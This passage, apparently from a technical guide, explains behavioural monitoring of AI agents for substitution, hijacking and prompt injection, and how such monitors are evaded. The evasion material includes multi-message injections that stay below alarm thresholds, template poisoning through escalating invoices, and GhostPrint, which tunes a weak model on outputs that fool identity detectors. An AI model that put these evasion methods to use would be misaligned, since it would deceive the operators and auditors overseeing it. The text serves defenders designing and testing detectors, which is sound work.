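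Repeating an ordinary statistical test after each new batch of data can cause many false alarms. *Who Drifted* (2026) compared ways of detecting changes in a language model that grades other models' answers. When the grading model had not changed, a test repeated on the most recent data raised false alarms in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another. A test designed to remain valid at every step did so in 3% of runs.

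CUSUM also needs a useful score to start with. *Amplify, Don't Create* (Corll, 2026) tested it on agent sessions in which the attacker spread instructions over several messages, each too mild to raise an alarm. CUSUM helped when the attacker's messages scored slightly above normal ones, but not when they scored the same, because there was no difference to accumulate. The experiments included only a handful of attacks, but the formula supports the same conclusion, since D is zero or less when the scores are the same.

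The rule therefore suits a substitution or credential takeover, where the new model or the intruder keeps acting. It helps little against an injection that causes one fraudulent payment in an otherwise normal session, because the payment adds to W only once. The company needs a check strict enough to block that payment before the tool executes it.

### Choosing the threshold

An operator can choose a threshold in this order:

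1. Decide what an alarm will do. If it sends a finished session to a reviewer, count errors per session. If it blocks payments, count errors per payment.
2. Collect genuine sessions that played no part in building the template, including awkward ones such as approved changes of bank account. Record the highest score in each.
3. Work out the largest acceptable false-positive rate from the staff's capacity. If they can review 50 alarms per 1,000 sessions, it is about 5%, minus some room for true alarms. Set the threshold from the recorded maxima.
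4. Stage hijacks of the kind that would do the most damage, run the agent on them, and measure recall at that threshold and at a few others.
5. Calculate the cost of each threshold at several plausible attack rates.
6. Run the detector on new sessions without acting on its alarms, and check that the false-positive rate is what step 3 predicted.

For step 5, the expected cost per session is

π (1 − TPR) × (cost of a missed hijack) + [π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR] × (cost of a review).

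Suppose a missed hijack costs the purchasing company $5,000 and a review costs $50, and that a review always prevents the loss. These are invented results for 1,000 sessions at three thresholds:

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Alarms, 20 hijacks | Cost, 20 hijacks | Alarms, 1 hijack | Cost, 1 hijack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 20% | 214 | $20,700 | 201 | $10,500 |
| Medium | 70% | 3% | 43 | $32,200 | 31 | $3,000 |
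| High | 50% | 0.5% | 15 | $50,700 | 5 | $2,800 |

With 20 hijacks, the low threshold costs the least even though only 8% of its alarms are true, because a review costs much less than a missed hijack. A detector with low precision can therefore still be worth using. But the company can review only 50 alarms, so it would have to use the medium threshold or hire more reviewers. Hiring would save money if the reviewers still took alarms seriously after a dozen false ones in a row, since 171 more reviews would cost about $8,500 and prevent $20,000 in losses.

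With one hijack, the low threshold costs more than three times as much as either of the others. If the company doesn't know the attack rate, the medium threshold is a reasonable place to start, because it fits the staff's capacity and is never the most expensive. The company can then estimate the rate from the staff's reviews. If the staff confirm 7 hijacks in 10,000 sessions and the detector's recall is 70%, about 10 hijacks probably took place, or 1 per 1,000 sessions. The company can recalculate the costs with that figure.

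## Separating legitimate change from compromise

A genuine agent can stop matching its template because its operator gave it a new task or its provider updated the model. Huang and colleagues describe distinguishing such legitimate changes from a compromise as an unsolved problem for behavioral checks on agents. False alarms accumulate if the template is never updated, but continually updating it from recent sessions can add an attacker's behavior to it. For most operators, the safest approach is to log each change they make, record a new template afterward, and keep the old one for comparison.

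### How quickly a person's template ages

Template aging is the growing mismatch between a stored template and a genuine subject's later behavior. *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics* measured it in 85 people over eight weeks. Each week they typed 40 assigned passwords, four times each. The researchers compared each template with typing from the same week and from up to seven weeks later, using four methods:

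| Method | Equal error rate, same week | Equal error rate, seven weeks later | False rejects with false accepts held to 1%, all gaps combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the average timings | 21.0% | 33.1% | 91.5% |
| Boosted decision trees | 17.2% | 27.0% | 79.7% |
| Recurrent neural network | 27.2% | 37.1% | 95.2% |
| Transformer | 14.6% | 25.5% | 86.4% |

The chance of a wrong decision rose by about 1.7 percentage points each week, starting in the first weeks. The ranking of the methods by equal error rate never changed, so a company could choose a method by its accuracy at enrollment and manage aging by enrolling people again. However, none of the four methods would be usable at a strict threshold.

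The design may exaggerate the effect of time. Only templates from the first week could be tested after a seven-week gap, and these contained less typing than later ones. But cutting the templates from five enrollment sessions to one raised the transformer's average error rate by less than two points, so template size probably explains little of the 11-point rise in its error rate.

Practice may explain more of the change in how people type. *Study of Intra- and Inter-user Variance in Password Keystroke Dynamics* (Ayotte, Banavar and colleagues, 2021) reanalyzed Killourhy and Maxion's benchmark data and found that people typed the password almost 30% faster in the eighth session than in the first. Rare combinations, such as a letter followed by a digit, changed the most. How long people held each key down hardly changed, so a template that relied more on hold times might last longer.

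A rise of 1.7 points a week can't continue for long, since it would bring even the transformer to 50%, the level of guessing, in about 21 weeks. Ayotte and colleagues cite a study of 30 people's free typing over a year and a half, in which old profiles still worked with 1.84% false accepts and 6.67% false rejects. That study used different text and methods, so the comparison doesn't show why its profiles lasted, but some typing habits are stable for much longer than eight weeks.

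In *FETA*, Georgiev, Eberz and colleagues (2022) recorded touchscreen strokes from 470 people in up to 31 daily sessions. The equal error rate was 3.8 percentage points lower when the training strokes came from random days than when they all came before the test. Part of that difference is probably due to drift, which random selection hides. *FETA* also cites a six-month touch study with promising results. Frank and colleagues found low error rates after a week but still ruled out touch as the only check over long periods.

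An agent's model weights stay the same until someone updates them. Unless the agent has a long-term memory, its behavior is therefore more likely to change abruptly than to drift the way a typist's does with practice.

### How a template can follow its subject

Ayotte and colleagues found that the equal error rate rose steadily over later sessions when they kept the first session as the template, but not when they rebuilt the template after every session. However, they knew that every sample they added was genuine, which a live system has to determine. The survey *Adaptability of current keystroke and mouse behavioral biometric systems* concludes that current systems cannot adapt to changes in behavior. Ayotte and colleagues' result suggests that choosing which samples to add is harder than the statistics of updating the template.

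*Hybrid Template Update System for Unimodal Biometric Systems* (Giot, Rosenberger and Dorizzi, 2012) describes a system that uses one threshold for accepting a sample and a stricter one for adding it to the template. For example, a sample might pass if its distance from the template is 10 or less but enter the template only if the distance is 5 or less. Each added sample replaces the oldest one if the system uses a sliding window, while a growing window keeps them all.

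They measured two errors:

impostor update rate = (impostor samples added) / (impostor samples tested)

genuine miss rate = (genuine samples not added) / (genuine samples tested)

If 6 of 300 impostor samples and 490 of 700 genuine ones enter the template, 2% of the impostor samples are wrongly included and 30% of the genuine ones are wrongly left out. Most of the methods that Giot and colleagues compared reduced one of these errors but increased the other.

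The strict threshold also excludes the genuine samples that differ most from the template, which are the most useful for updating it. Automatic updating can therefore follow gradual changes but not sudden ones, such as a new harness, and sudden changes are more common for agents.

The operator may also have to tighten the acceptance threshold as the template grows. If the system scores a sample by its closest match in the template, adding entries can only bring impostors closer, so false accepts will rise if the threshold stays the same.

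### How an attacker can poison the updates

An attacker can exploit automatic updates by submitting samples just close enough to pass. Each accepted sample moves the template toward the attacker, which makes the next one more likely to pass. Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019), in *Biometric Backdoors*, simulated this attack on face recognition. The attacker submits photographs of themselves wearing glasses with colored frames, designed to make their face look more like the victim's to the recognition network. When the system accepts a photograph, it adds it to the template. The attack succeeds once the system accepts more than half of the attacker's photographs without the glasses.

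They tried it on 1,000 pairs of attackers and victims, starting from templates of ten genuine photographs. These are the success rates for one network:

| How the system compares a new photograph | After 1 added sample | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the average of the template | 1% | 9% | 77% |
| With an average that favors recent samples | 6% | 55% | 95% |
| With the closest sample in the template | 40% | 93% | 95% |

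Favoring recent samples helps a template stay accurate as its owner changes, but here it also made the attack much faster. The figures are for attackers who know the network; those who had to prepare on a different one succeeded in about 15% of cases.

The system's ordinary error rates hardly changed during the attack, because it still recognized the victim and rejected almost everyone else. An operator who monitored only those rates would not notice the attack.

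Nobody in these studies poisoned an agent's template, but the same arithmetic would apply. Suppose the purchasing company accepts payments up to 5% above the largest one in the template, the margin Praetor uses, and adds every accepted payment to the template. If the largest so far is $8,000, a fraudulent supplier could bill $8,400, then $8,820, and so on. The 19th invoice could exceed $20,000 without raising an alarm, whereas a fixed template would have flagged the second invoice.

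The simplest defense is to require other proof of identity before each update. Lovisotto and colleagues give the example of Windows Hello, where the user must first enter a PIN or password.

Their own defense looks at the direction of the updates. Poisoning samples all pull the template toward the attacker, while genuine ones usually vary in several directions. If Δᵢ is the difference between the template's average and sample i, the system calculates

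cos θ = (Δᵢ · Δᵢ₊₁) / (‖Δᵢ‖ ‖Δᵢ₊₁‖)

for each pair of successive samples and rejects pairs with a value close to 1. This detected more than 99% of attacks by the second added sample. The price was that it also rejected about 8% of genuine pairs on the same network, and about 14% when the person wore glasses, because glasses shift every photograph in a similar direction. The test also needs two samples, which may be too late for a system that compares new samples with the closest one in the template.

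This defense would probably flag a revised prompt as an attack, since the revision could shift every later session in the same direction. For agents, the method is better suited to detecting a change than to determining whether the change is malicious.

### What changes a genuine agent

To decide that, the operator needs to know what else changed at the time. These are the main possibilities:

| Change | Does the operator know? | Signals likely to change |
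|---|---|---|
| New task | Yes, if the operator assigned it | Choice and order of tools, number of steps, clicks and scrolling |
| Long history | Yes, the harness can measure it | Writing, answers to probes such as random numbers |
| Summarized context | Yes, if the operator's harness writes the summary | Number of searches, habits copied from earlier text |
| New tools | Usually, but an outside service may rename or add tools | Tool names and their order |
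| Revised prompt or harness | Yes, unless the harness updates automatically | Writing, actions and timing |
| Provider's update of the model | Only if the provider announces it or the operator notices | Potentially all of them |
| Planned routing to another model | Yes, if the operator controls the routing | Potentially all of them, though an inherited history can hide the change |

Several of these legitimate changes have caused detection failures in published tests. Tian's probes flagged genuine models after long conversations, unfamiliar tools more than tripled one detector's false-positive rate, and a new harness reduced the browser classifier's accuracy to chance.

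A provider's update may change the fingerprint as much as a substitution would. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, an update isn't a substitution if the name the company pays for legitimately covers the new version. The company can avoid this ambiguity by requesting a fixed version, if the provider offers one.

An operator could run the same few test tasks every day and compare the agent's behavior on them with its behavior in live sessions. If both change in the same way on the same day, the model or its server has probably changed, though this won't show whether the provider updated the model or a reseller replaced it. If only the live sessions change, the cause is more likely to be a new kind of work, a prompt injection, an intruder, or a reseller that recognizes the tests and handles them differently.

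### New models with old habits

When the company itself changes the agent's model, loading the new model's template may not be enough. *New Model, Old Habits*, the study of inherited behavior that Tian cites, shows why. In October 2026, its researchers tested agents on series of related jobs, such as buying six compatible products within one budget, one product per session. Partway through each series, they replaced the model and gave the new one the history.

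They measured habits such as the number of words in a search query. If model Y takes over from model X, the normalized shift is

π = (v_after − v_Y) / (v_X − v_Y),

where v_X and v_Y are the two models' averages when each works from its own history, and v_after is Y's average after the switch. At 0, Y has kept its own habit. At 1, it has fully adopted X's.

Suppose the old model averages 12 words per query and the new one averages 6 in its own sessions. If the new model averages 11 after the switch, it has shifted (11 − 6) / (12 − 6) = 0.83 of the way toward the old model's average. Checking it against a template built from its own sessions would raise a false alarm, while checking it against the old model's template might miss the switch.

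The measured shifts on the shopping jobs were about as large when the new model received the full history:

| Old model → new model | Full history | Reasoning removed | Summary only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B → Qwen3.5-27B | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3.5-27B → Qwen3.5-4B | 0.94 | 0.44 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3.5-4B → DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash → Qwen3.5-4B | 0.97 | 0.61 | −0.08 |

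Working from its own history, the larger Qwen model wrote 8.2 words per query and the smaller one 3.8. After inheriting the smaller model's history, the larger one wrote only about 4.5. (A negative shift means that the new model moved slightly away from the old one's habit.)

Some habits were more stable, including how much reasoning a model wrote per call. On web searches, DeepSeek wrote about seven times as much as the smaller Qwen model, and each kept most of its own habit after taking over from the other, with shifts of 0.21 and 0.10. Measuring the amount of reasoning would help detect a switch, but many commercial services don't show it to customers.

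Summarizing the history reduces the copying but can itself change behavior. On the web-search jobs, the larger Qwen model's searches per session rose from 4.3 to about 9.6 when it worked from summaries of the smaller model's sessions. The smaller model's rose from 3.0 to about 8.4 in the reverse case. Both searched far more than either did with its own full history, so imitation can't explain the increase. Part of it may arise because the researchers stopped counting when the context became so long that the harness had to compress it, and summaries delay that point.

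When the harness compressed a long context during a job, the new model lost most of the habits it had copied and behaved more as it usually does. An alarm right after compression could therefore come from a model switch that happened much earlier. The operator should record when the harness compresses the context so that reviewers can check for this.

These results come from single runs of open models. The researchers chose features that clearly separated the two Qwen models, and they switched models only between sessions. The shifts may differ in size for other agents, but a template built from a model's fresh sessions is a poor reference for the same model when it has inherited a history.

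### Planned switches that look like fraud

Users can also change models in the middle of a task. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) note in *The Handoff Tax* that the coding agents Kiro, Codex and Claude Code all have a command for this. To measure the effects of switching, they ran 500 programming tasks with switches between a cheap and an expensive model, in both directions and at seven points. When the new model received the full history, no message told it that another model had done the earlier work.

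Here are the averages for switches from Claude Opus 4.7 to the cheaper Haiku 4.5. The edited files always remained in place, and only the record of the earlier work varied:

| Who did the work, and what Haiku received | Tasks solved | Steps per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus alone | 75.8% | 35 | $0.85 |
| Opus, then Haiku with the full history | 65.6% | 58 | $0.51 |
| Opus, then Haiku with Opus's summary | 66.8% | 54 | $0.52 |
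| Opus, then Haiku with no history | 60.9% | 79 | $0.59 |
| Haiku alone | 54.6% | 79 | $0.41 |

The number of steps depends heavily on how much of the session history the new model receives. After the switch, Haiku took 1.6 times as many steps with no history as with a summary, and in a similar test with two OpenAI models the factor was 2.0. A template for "Haiku after a switch" would therefore be of little use unless it specified how the harness passes on the history.

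An honest switch is hard to distinguish from a dishonest one because an operator who moves to a cheaper model once the hard thinking is done saves money in the same way as a reseller who does so secretly. Both Ganz and colleagues and *New Model, Old Habits* found that a weaker model generally does better with a record of the stronger one's work than without it. The full history also encourages the new model to copy the old one's habits. The behavior may be identical in the two cases, and only the operator's record of planned switches can distinguish them.

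The quality of the work is a weak sign that the model has changed. When GPT-5.6 Luna replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with the full history, the share of tasks solved fell only from 85.8% to 81.0%. A company would need roughly 900 tasks each from before and after the change to detect a drop of that size reliably.

When Opus, the stronger model, took over from Haiku with the full history, it closed less than half of the quality gap and cost $1.61 per task. Discarding Haiku's attempt and restarting with Opus would have closed the whole gap for $0.90. Restarting also makes the behavioral check easier, because the new model has no history to copy and its ordinary template applies. The quality and cost advantage of restarting may not hold for other work. When users revealed their requirements gradually over a conversation, switching to the stronger model recovered 86% of the gap on average and cost less than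 using that model throughout.

### What each remedy can miss

An operator can allow for legitimate change in several ways, each of which gives an attacker some room:

| Remedy | Changes it handles well | Attacks it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Separate templates for each task and harness | Familiar jobs in varying proportions | An injection that makes the agent do one of its other usual jobs |
| References with the same history | Long histories, summaries, inherited habits | Hijacks, because the references contain the same injected text |
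| Enrolling again after logged changes | New tools, prompts, harnesses and planned models | Attacks already under way at enrollment, or before the new template is ready |
| An adaptive template beside a frozen one | Gradual drift | Slow poisoning, if a match with either template is enough |

Separate templates are reliable only if the detector chooses the right one. If a hijacked agent can say it is paying invoices, the detector will compare it with sessions in which payments are normal. The task label should therefore come from the company's own record of what it asked the agent to do. Separate templates also divide the enrollment data. The 299 genuine sessions were enough for a 1% false-positive rate, but dividing them equally among six jobs would support a limit of only about 6% for each. The company would have to collect more sessions, tolerate more false alarms, or loosen the thresholds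 by guesswork and miss more attacks.

References with the same history, as in LINEUP, handle inherited habits better than any stored template, but are suitable only for checking the model's identity.

Enrolling again is the best remedy for changes the operator makes. Before release, the company can run the old and new versions on the same trusted tasks, about 50 times each at first, and save a template for both so that it knows what difference the change makes. If a new prompt asks for shorter explanations, getting them after the release is no cause for alarm, but a payment to an unfamiliar account still is. Suppressing every alarm for a week after a change would give attackers an obvious time to strike. Until the new template is ready, the company has to rely on checks that don't use one, such as its list of approved accounts.

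With a frozen template beside an adaptive one, the rule for combining them matters most. Suppose that each template wrongly accepts 5% of impostors and wrongly rejects 5% of genuine sessions, and that their errors are independent:

| Rule for passing | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Match either template | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| Match both templates | 0.25% | 9.75% |

Real errors would overlap, so the differences would be smaller. Giot and colleagues found that pairing a frozen template with a growing one, and using whichever was closer to the sample, admitted more impostor samples than any other method they tried. The method with the best trade-off paired a sliding window with a growing window and had no frozen template.

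A frozen template is more useful as a limit on how far the adaptive one can move. In the example of the rising invoices, the second payment, of $8,820, would pass the adaptive template but fail the frozen one, and the company could have someone review the discrepancy. Genuine price increases would also trigger some reviews.

*Seamless Multimodal Biometrics for Continuous Personalised Wellbeing Monitoring* (2023) describes a middle option that freezes 25%, 50% or 75% of a person's enrollment samples and lets the others change. If a system compares new samples with the template's average and half the template is frozen, an attacker who replaced the other half could move the average only halfway toward their own. Freezing samples wouldn't protect a system that looks for the closest match, because the attacker would need only one bad sample in the template.

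The purchasing company should also not add a session to any template just because it passed the check. It could wait until someone has matched the payments against approved orders and the suppliers have confirmed that the money arrived. Confirmation might take weeks, and in the meantime the template would be out of date and cause more false alarms.

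## Testing the detector against imitation

An impostor who expects a behavioral check can try to copy the behavior it measures. Most published error rates don't account for this, because the impostors in the tests were other people or models acting as usual. When impostors did try to imitate their targets, volunteers passed most checks of touchscreen behavior, and a cheap model tuned to resemble a more expensive one passed one identity test in up to 95% of trials. Imitation is harder if the defender varies the test unpredictably or the impostor has to do real work at the same time.

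### What the impostor knows

| Impostor | What the impostor has | Purchasing example |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no effort | Access only | A reseller swaps in a cheaper model and leaves it unchanged |
| Knows the target's behavior | Recordings or samples of the target | The reseller collects the genuine model's replies and has the cheaper model copy them |
| Also knows the detector's score | The samples and a working copy of the detector | The reseller trains the cheaper model on whichever replies pass |

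Testing impostors who don't try to imitate anyone takes almost no extra work. Once 50 volunteers have supplied data for their own templates, a researcher can compare each person's data with the other 49 templates and get 2,450 impostor tests without recruiting anyone else. Testing imitation requires recruiting, training and usually paying new participants. Khan and colleagues searched Google Scholar for their survey of mouse dynamics and found 581 results that also mentioned intrusion detection, but only seven that mentioned a spoof attack.

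Some researchers also thought imitation was infeasible. *Targeted Mimicry Attacks on Touch Input Based Implicit Authentication Schemes* (Khan, Hengartner and Vogel, 2016; a different Khan) notes that the developers of two touch systems, including Touchalytics, admitted they had not tested their systems against imitation. Both groups argued that an onlooker can't see features such as finger pressure.

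### Learning to type like someone else

Tey, Gupta and Gao (2013), in *I can be You*, tested imitation against the detector that had done best in Killourhy and Maxion's comparison. It scores a typed password by

score = Σ |tⱼ − x̄ⱼ| / dⱼ,

where tⱼ is one of the timings in the new sample, x̄ⱼ is the victim's average for that timing, and dⱼ is how much the victim usually varies. A low score passes. Suppose a victim holds a key for 100 milliseconds on average. An impostor who holds it for 130 adds 3 to the score if the victim usually varies by 10 milliseconds, but only 1 if the victim varies by 30.

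The researchers assigned each of 84 impostors one of ten victims. The impostors first typed the victim's password 200 times without seeing the victim's timings. A week later, they practiced for 30 to 45 minutes with a program that displayed the victim's average timings, highlighted the largest differences and gave an approximate score. The program left out the variations dⱼ because an attacker with only a few recordings can't estimate them well.

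Fourteen of the best impostors returned for two more sessions. In the second of these, they saw the victim's complete template and the exact score, could take up to two hours, and could earn a bonus.

| Impostors | What they knew | False accepts, all attempts | False accepts, best 20 attempts in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 people, easy password | Password only | 24% | Not given |
| The same | Average timings, approximate score | 47% | 63% |
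| 47 people, hard password | Password only | 20% | Not given |
| The same | Average timings, approximate score | 29% | 42% |
| 14 selected people, second practice session | Average timings, approximate score | Not given | 84% |
| The same, last session | Complete template, exact score | Not given | 99% |

The paper's headline increase, from 24% to 63%, overstates how much the impostors improved because it compares all of their early attempts with their best run of later ones. If we count all attempts both times, false accepts roughly doubled for the easy password, and the rise for the hard one could be due to chance. But an attacker can practice in private and attack only when ready, so the average over all attempts probably understates the danger.

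Sixteen of the 84 people did worse after training with the approximate score, partly because coming closer to the victim by that measure didn't always improve the exact score. This suggests that knowing the exact score helps an attacker. However, the last session also offered more time and money, so the rise from 84% to 99% isn't all due to better information.

A stricter threshold didn't help much against trained impostors. For one victim, Tey and colleagues found the threshold at which the detector wrongly rejected her as often as it wrongly accepted her two imitators. Both error rates were 70%.

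### Copying touch, by hand and by robot

Khan, Hengartner and Vogel recruited 32 people to attack three touch systems, including Touchalytics. In one experiment, the attackers watched a video of the victim using a phone. It lasted less than a minute, and they could replay it as often as they liked. In the other experiment, they practiced with an app that used the victim's recorded strokes to tell them what to change. The attackers then had to find a particular fact or picture on the phone while imitating the victim.

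With thresholds strict enough to reject genuine users 20% of the time, the systems accepted between 0.2% and 4% of ordinary impostors. But 84% of the attacks based on videos and 86% of those based on the app succeeded. The attackers could try again after failing, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the false accept rates, but about 61% of the video attacks and 73% of the app attacks succeeded at the first attempt. An attack counted as successful if it passed a single check of eight strokes, so the experiment doesn't show how long the attackers could have continued undetected.

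Khan and colleagues told ten new attackers nothing about the features the systems measured, and 50% to 80% still succeeded, depending on the system. When they replayed successful app-trained attacks against a system the attacker hadn't trained for, 71% to 84% passed. The three systems measure many of the same features, so practice on one helps against another.

Machines can also imitate touch. Serwadda, Phoha and their coauthors taught a Lego robot to swipe (quoted in Schneier, 2016, *Hacking Gesture-Based Security*). Its forgeries raised the average false accept rate of seven detection algorithms by up to five times. According to Sophos News (2016), one version of the attack copied particular people's strokes, while the other used only patterns common in a large population.

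Serwadda and Phoha had already shown that forgeries based on common patterns can work well without any recordings of the victim. Khan and colleagues report that Serwadda and Phoha's earlier robot raised the equal error rate of touch systems from 5% to 50%, although it failed against up to 40% of victims because their strokes were too unusual. Forged typing, based on data from more than 3,000 people, raised another system's equal error rate from 28% to 84%. (A rate above 50% means that the forgeries tended to score better than the genuine users.) *K-means++ vs. Behavioral Biometrics* (2018) also describes automated attacks that forge a typing rhythm using only the victim's username and password.

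Some behavior, such as gait, is harder to copy. In a study that Khan and colleagues describe, people trained to walk like someone else failed to fool the detector. But when the researchers searched 100 people for those who already walked most like the victim, the equal error rate rose to as much as 80%. A dishonest provider could similarly try several cheap models and serve the one that most resembles the expensive model.

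### An attack that looks like normal work

An attacker who wants to stay within an agent's usual sequence of tool calls faces a problem that computer security researchers studied more than 20 years ago. Programs use system calls to ask the operating system to open files, send data and so on. One well-known type of monitor lists every sequence of six consecutive system calls a program makes in normal use, then later looks for sequences not on the list.

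In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto (2002) modified an existing attack program so that it still worked but evaded pH, a monitor of this type. They called this a mimicry attack. The attacker needed control of the program, an understanding of the monitor and a rough copy of the monitor's list of normal sequences. Wagner and Soto argue that the last two are easy to get, because popular security software rarely stays secret and the same program makes much the same calls on any similarly configured machine.

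The attack was possible partly because nearly every system call can be made harmless, so the attacker can add calls until the whole sequence looks normal. Almost all monitors of the time also ignored the calls' arguments, so opening a shared library to read it looked the same as opening the password file to change it.

Praetor, the firewall for agents, avoids the second weakness because it checks arguments as well as order. Wagner and Soto also point out that an attacker who waits for the right moment succeeds only if the harmful sequence is normal at some point. A narrower definition of normal allows less harm, as with the company's list of approved accounts.

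### From disguised writing to GhostPrint

Stylometry is also vulnerable to deliberate deception. Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt, in *Adversarial Stylometry* (2012), asked people with no background in the subject to disguise their writing or imitate another author. When people disguised their writing, the identification methods did about as well as guessing. Imitation succeeded up to 67% of the time, depending on the method. A substitute model would have to imitate the claimed model, because a reply that resembles no known model would still fail a check for the claimed one.

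*Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) tests whether a provider could tune a weak model to pass as a stronger one. It uses three pairs of models, each from a single family: Gemma 1.1 with 2 and 7 billion parameters, Qwen2 with 1.5 and 7 billion, and Phi-3 with 3.8 and 14 billion. The attack, GhostPrint, trains a small add-on to the weak model using the strong model's replies and the weak model's own replies that best fool a copy of the detector. The attacker knows the detector's method and the kind of questions it uses, but not the exact questions.

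The table gives the range across the three pairs for LLMmap, the classifier from Sun and colleagues, and the test from Gao and colleagues:

| Test | Accepted the weak model | Accepted it after tuning | Accepted the genuine strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap (answers to a few set questions) | 4–12% | 76–95% | 81–92% |
| Sun and colleagues (word choice and style) | 7–29% | 59–71% | 77–99% |
| Gao and colleagues (statistical comparison of texts) | 7–43% | 23–60% | 97–100% |

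LLMmap became almost useless. With Gemma, it accepted the tuned impostor slightly more often than the genuine model. The evidence against the statistical test is much weaker. All of its rates are multiples of one-thirtieth, so each probably comes from about 30 trials. If so, tuning raised acceptances for the Qwen pair only from 10 to 12, which could easily be chance.

Zhang and colleagues explain why narrow tests are easy to pass by analyzing a single layer of a model. Let W be the strong model's weights in that layer, W′ the weak model's, and R = W − W′. The add-on is a matrix AB of limited rank r, which means that it can correct the weak model's output in only r independent directions. For questions with internal representation x, the smallest average error that the attacker can achieve satisfies

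E‖Wx − (W′ + AB)x‖² ≤ ‖R‖² (λᵣ₊₁ + λᵣ₊₂ + …),

where λ₁, λ₂ and so on measure how much the questions vary in each direction, from most to least. If an audit always asks similar questions, nearly all of the variation is in the first few directions, the remaining terms are close to zero, and a small add-on can hide the difference. A whole model has many layers and is not linear, so this explains the result without proving that the attack will work elsewhere. It does suggest that auditors should ask varied questions.

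Tuning also copied the genuine model's style without its ability. The tuned Gemma model solved 9% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 11% before tuning and 50% for the genuine model. A customer could notice a gap that large, but the gap for Phi-3 was smaller (78% against 86%) and would take many more problems to detect reliably.

These were small, old models that answered questions without using tools, so the results may not apply to a current purchasing agent. Wang and colleagues tried two simpler tricks against LIDAR, their test for coding agents, with six models. Hiding the model's name reduced accuracy from 97.2% to 91.7% in one harness but did not reduce it in another. Reformatting the final replies had no effect, presumably because much of the evidence is in the agent's actions. They did not run the most important experiment, which would test a model tuned to copy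 another's actions.

### Phone agents that try to look human

Imitating a person's actions with an agent has proved harder than imitating a model's answers. In *Turing Test on Screen*, Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) recorded people and agents using 21 phone apps. Ordinary agents swiped in straight lines, held each tap for almost no time, and sometimes paused for more than a minute while the model worked. A classifier using 24 features of each swipe distinguished these agents from people with at least 99.5% accuracy.

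The researchers then gave the agents swipes adapted from recordings of people and taps of human length. In some tests, they also filled the long pauses with small, unnecessary actions. These are the shares of tasks that the agents completed:

| Type of app | Unaltered agent | Human-like swipes and taps | The same, with filler actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | 48% | 56% | 45% |
| Shopping | 81% | 71% | 60% |
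| Video | 61% | 84% | 75% |
| Trip planning | 75% | 71% | 15% |
| Office and learning | 58% | 52% | 29% |

The changes made simple rules much less accurate. The accuracy of a check on tap length fell from almost perfect to between 61% and 63%. Filler actions lowered the accuracy of a check on pauses to between 50% and 60%, when guessing would score 50%. But the best classifier was still right at least 97.7% of the time in live sessions. Filler actions even made the swipes easier to recognize, because the fillers repeated the same movements.

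Some of the differences in task success are probably noise, since human-like swipes should not make an agent better at finding videos. The drop in success at trip planning is too large to dismiss as noise. The filler actions sometimes changed what was on the screen without the agent's knowledge, so its plan no longer worked. The results from live sessions don't support Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that agents can look human without losing performance.

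An intruder who imitates the purchasing agent may have an easier task, because one program can reproduce another's instant taps and straight swipes exactly.

### What makes imitation harder

Keeping the detector secret helps only if the attacker can't learn enough from similar detectors. The touch attackers did well without knowing which system they faced, and Wagner and Soto expected the monitor's software to leak. Zhang and colleagues add that an audit must be public for others to trust its verdict.

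A secret that the defender can choose at random is more useful. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) describes how to recognize a model by which of two words it prefers in response to specially designed prompts. Attackers who knew the prompts and word pairs could escape detection completely. Those who knew the method but not the word pairs did much worse, and those with only a general idea of the method almost always failed. These attackers were trying to hide a model's identity, so the results may differ for attackers who try to make one model imitate another.

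*Forgery-Resistant Touch-based Authentication on Mobile Devices* applies the same idea to people. The phone uses a random secret that subtly affects how the user touches the screen, so an attacker can't rely on old recordings to predict what will pass next time. In a test with 25 people, the equal error rate under targeted forgery was 18 percentage points lower than for earlier touch systems. The purchasing company could similarly vary the written explanation its payment tool requires, if it has enrolled the genuine agent on every version.

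The company also has to keep the detector's decisions from revealing the score. An attacker who can try repeatedly and see which attempts pass has a crude version of the score. Resellers that generate several replies and send the one that looks most genuine need the score too, so an auditor should not report a verdict after every reply.

Combining several tests makes imitation harder, but it also rejects more genuine agents. Zhang and colleagues trained one version of each weak model to fool all three tests. If the tests' errors were independent, these versions would pass all three 8% to 21% of the time, and the genuine models would pass 68% to 91% of the time. The errors probably aren't independent, since two of the tests measure similar aspects of the text. A company would gain more by combining a test of writing with a test of something the impostor has to change separately, such as the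 order of tool calls.

Some imitators do worse when they also have to do useful work. The touch attackers' failure rate rose by 25 percentage points when they first switched from tracing the victim's strokes to searching for information without feedback, but it fell again with practice. GhostPrint showed almost no such conflict, because a model can change its style without changing its answers much. An intruder who makes one fraudulent payment also has very little behavior to imitate. The most robust features are therefore those that the attacker can't imitate without giving up the goal, such as which account receives the money.

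### A test for each impostor

A company that wants to know how its detector performs against imitation could test it as follows:

1. Set the threshold from genuine sessions, then freeze the threshold and the template. Otherwise, impostor sessions could corrupt the template during the test.
2. Run impostors that make no effort, including other models, other harnesses and simple scripts. Report the closest match separately, because an attacker can choose it.
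3. Give a second group of testers recordings of genuine sessions but no access to the detector. Set a limit on their time and money, and publish it.
4. Give a third group the same recordings and a working copy of the detector with its score. Test the result on new tasks, with a new random secret if the detector uses one.
5. Make every impostor pursue a realistic goal, such as sending a payment to the wrong account or replacing an expensive model without making the work noticeably worse. Record whether it passed the check and whether it also reached the goal.
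6. Count every attempt in the final test, not just the best run. Report how many impostors passed at the first attempt, how many actions the others completed before an alarm, and how many the detector never caught.

The company should run the test separately for substitution, credential takeover and injection, because the attacker must imitate something different in each case. For injection, the testers should write instructions that achieve the attacker's goal while staying close to normal work.

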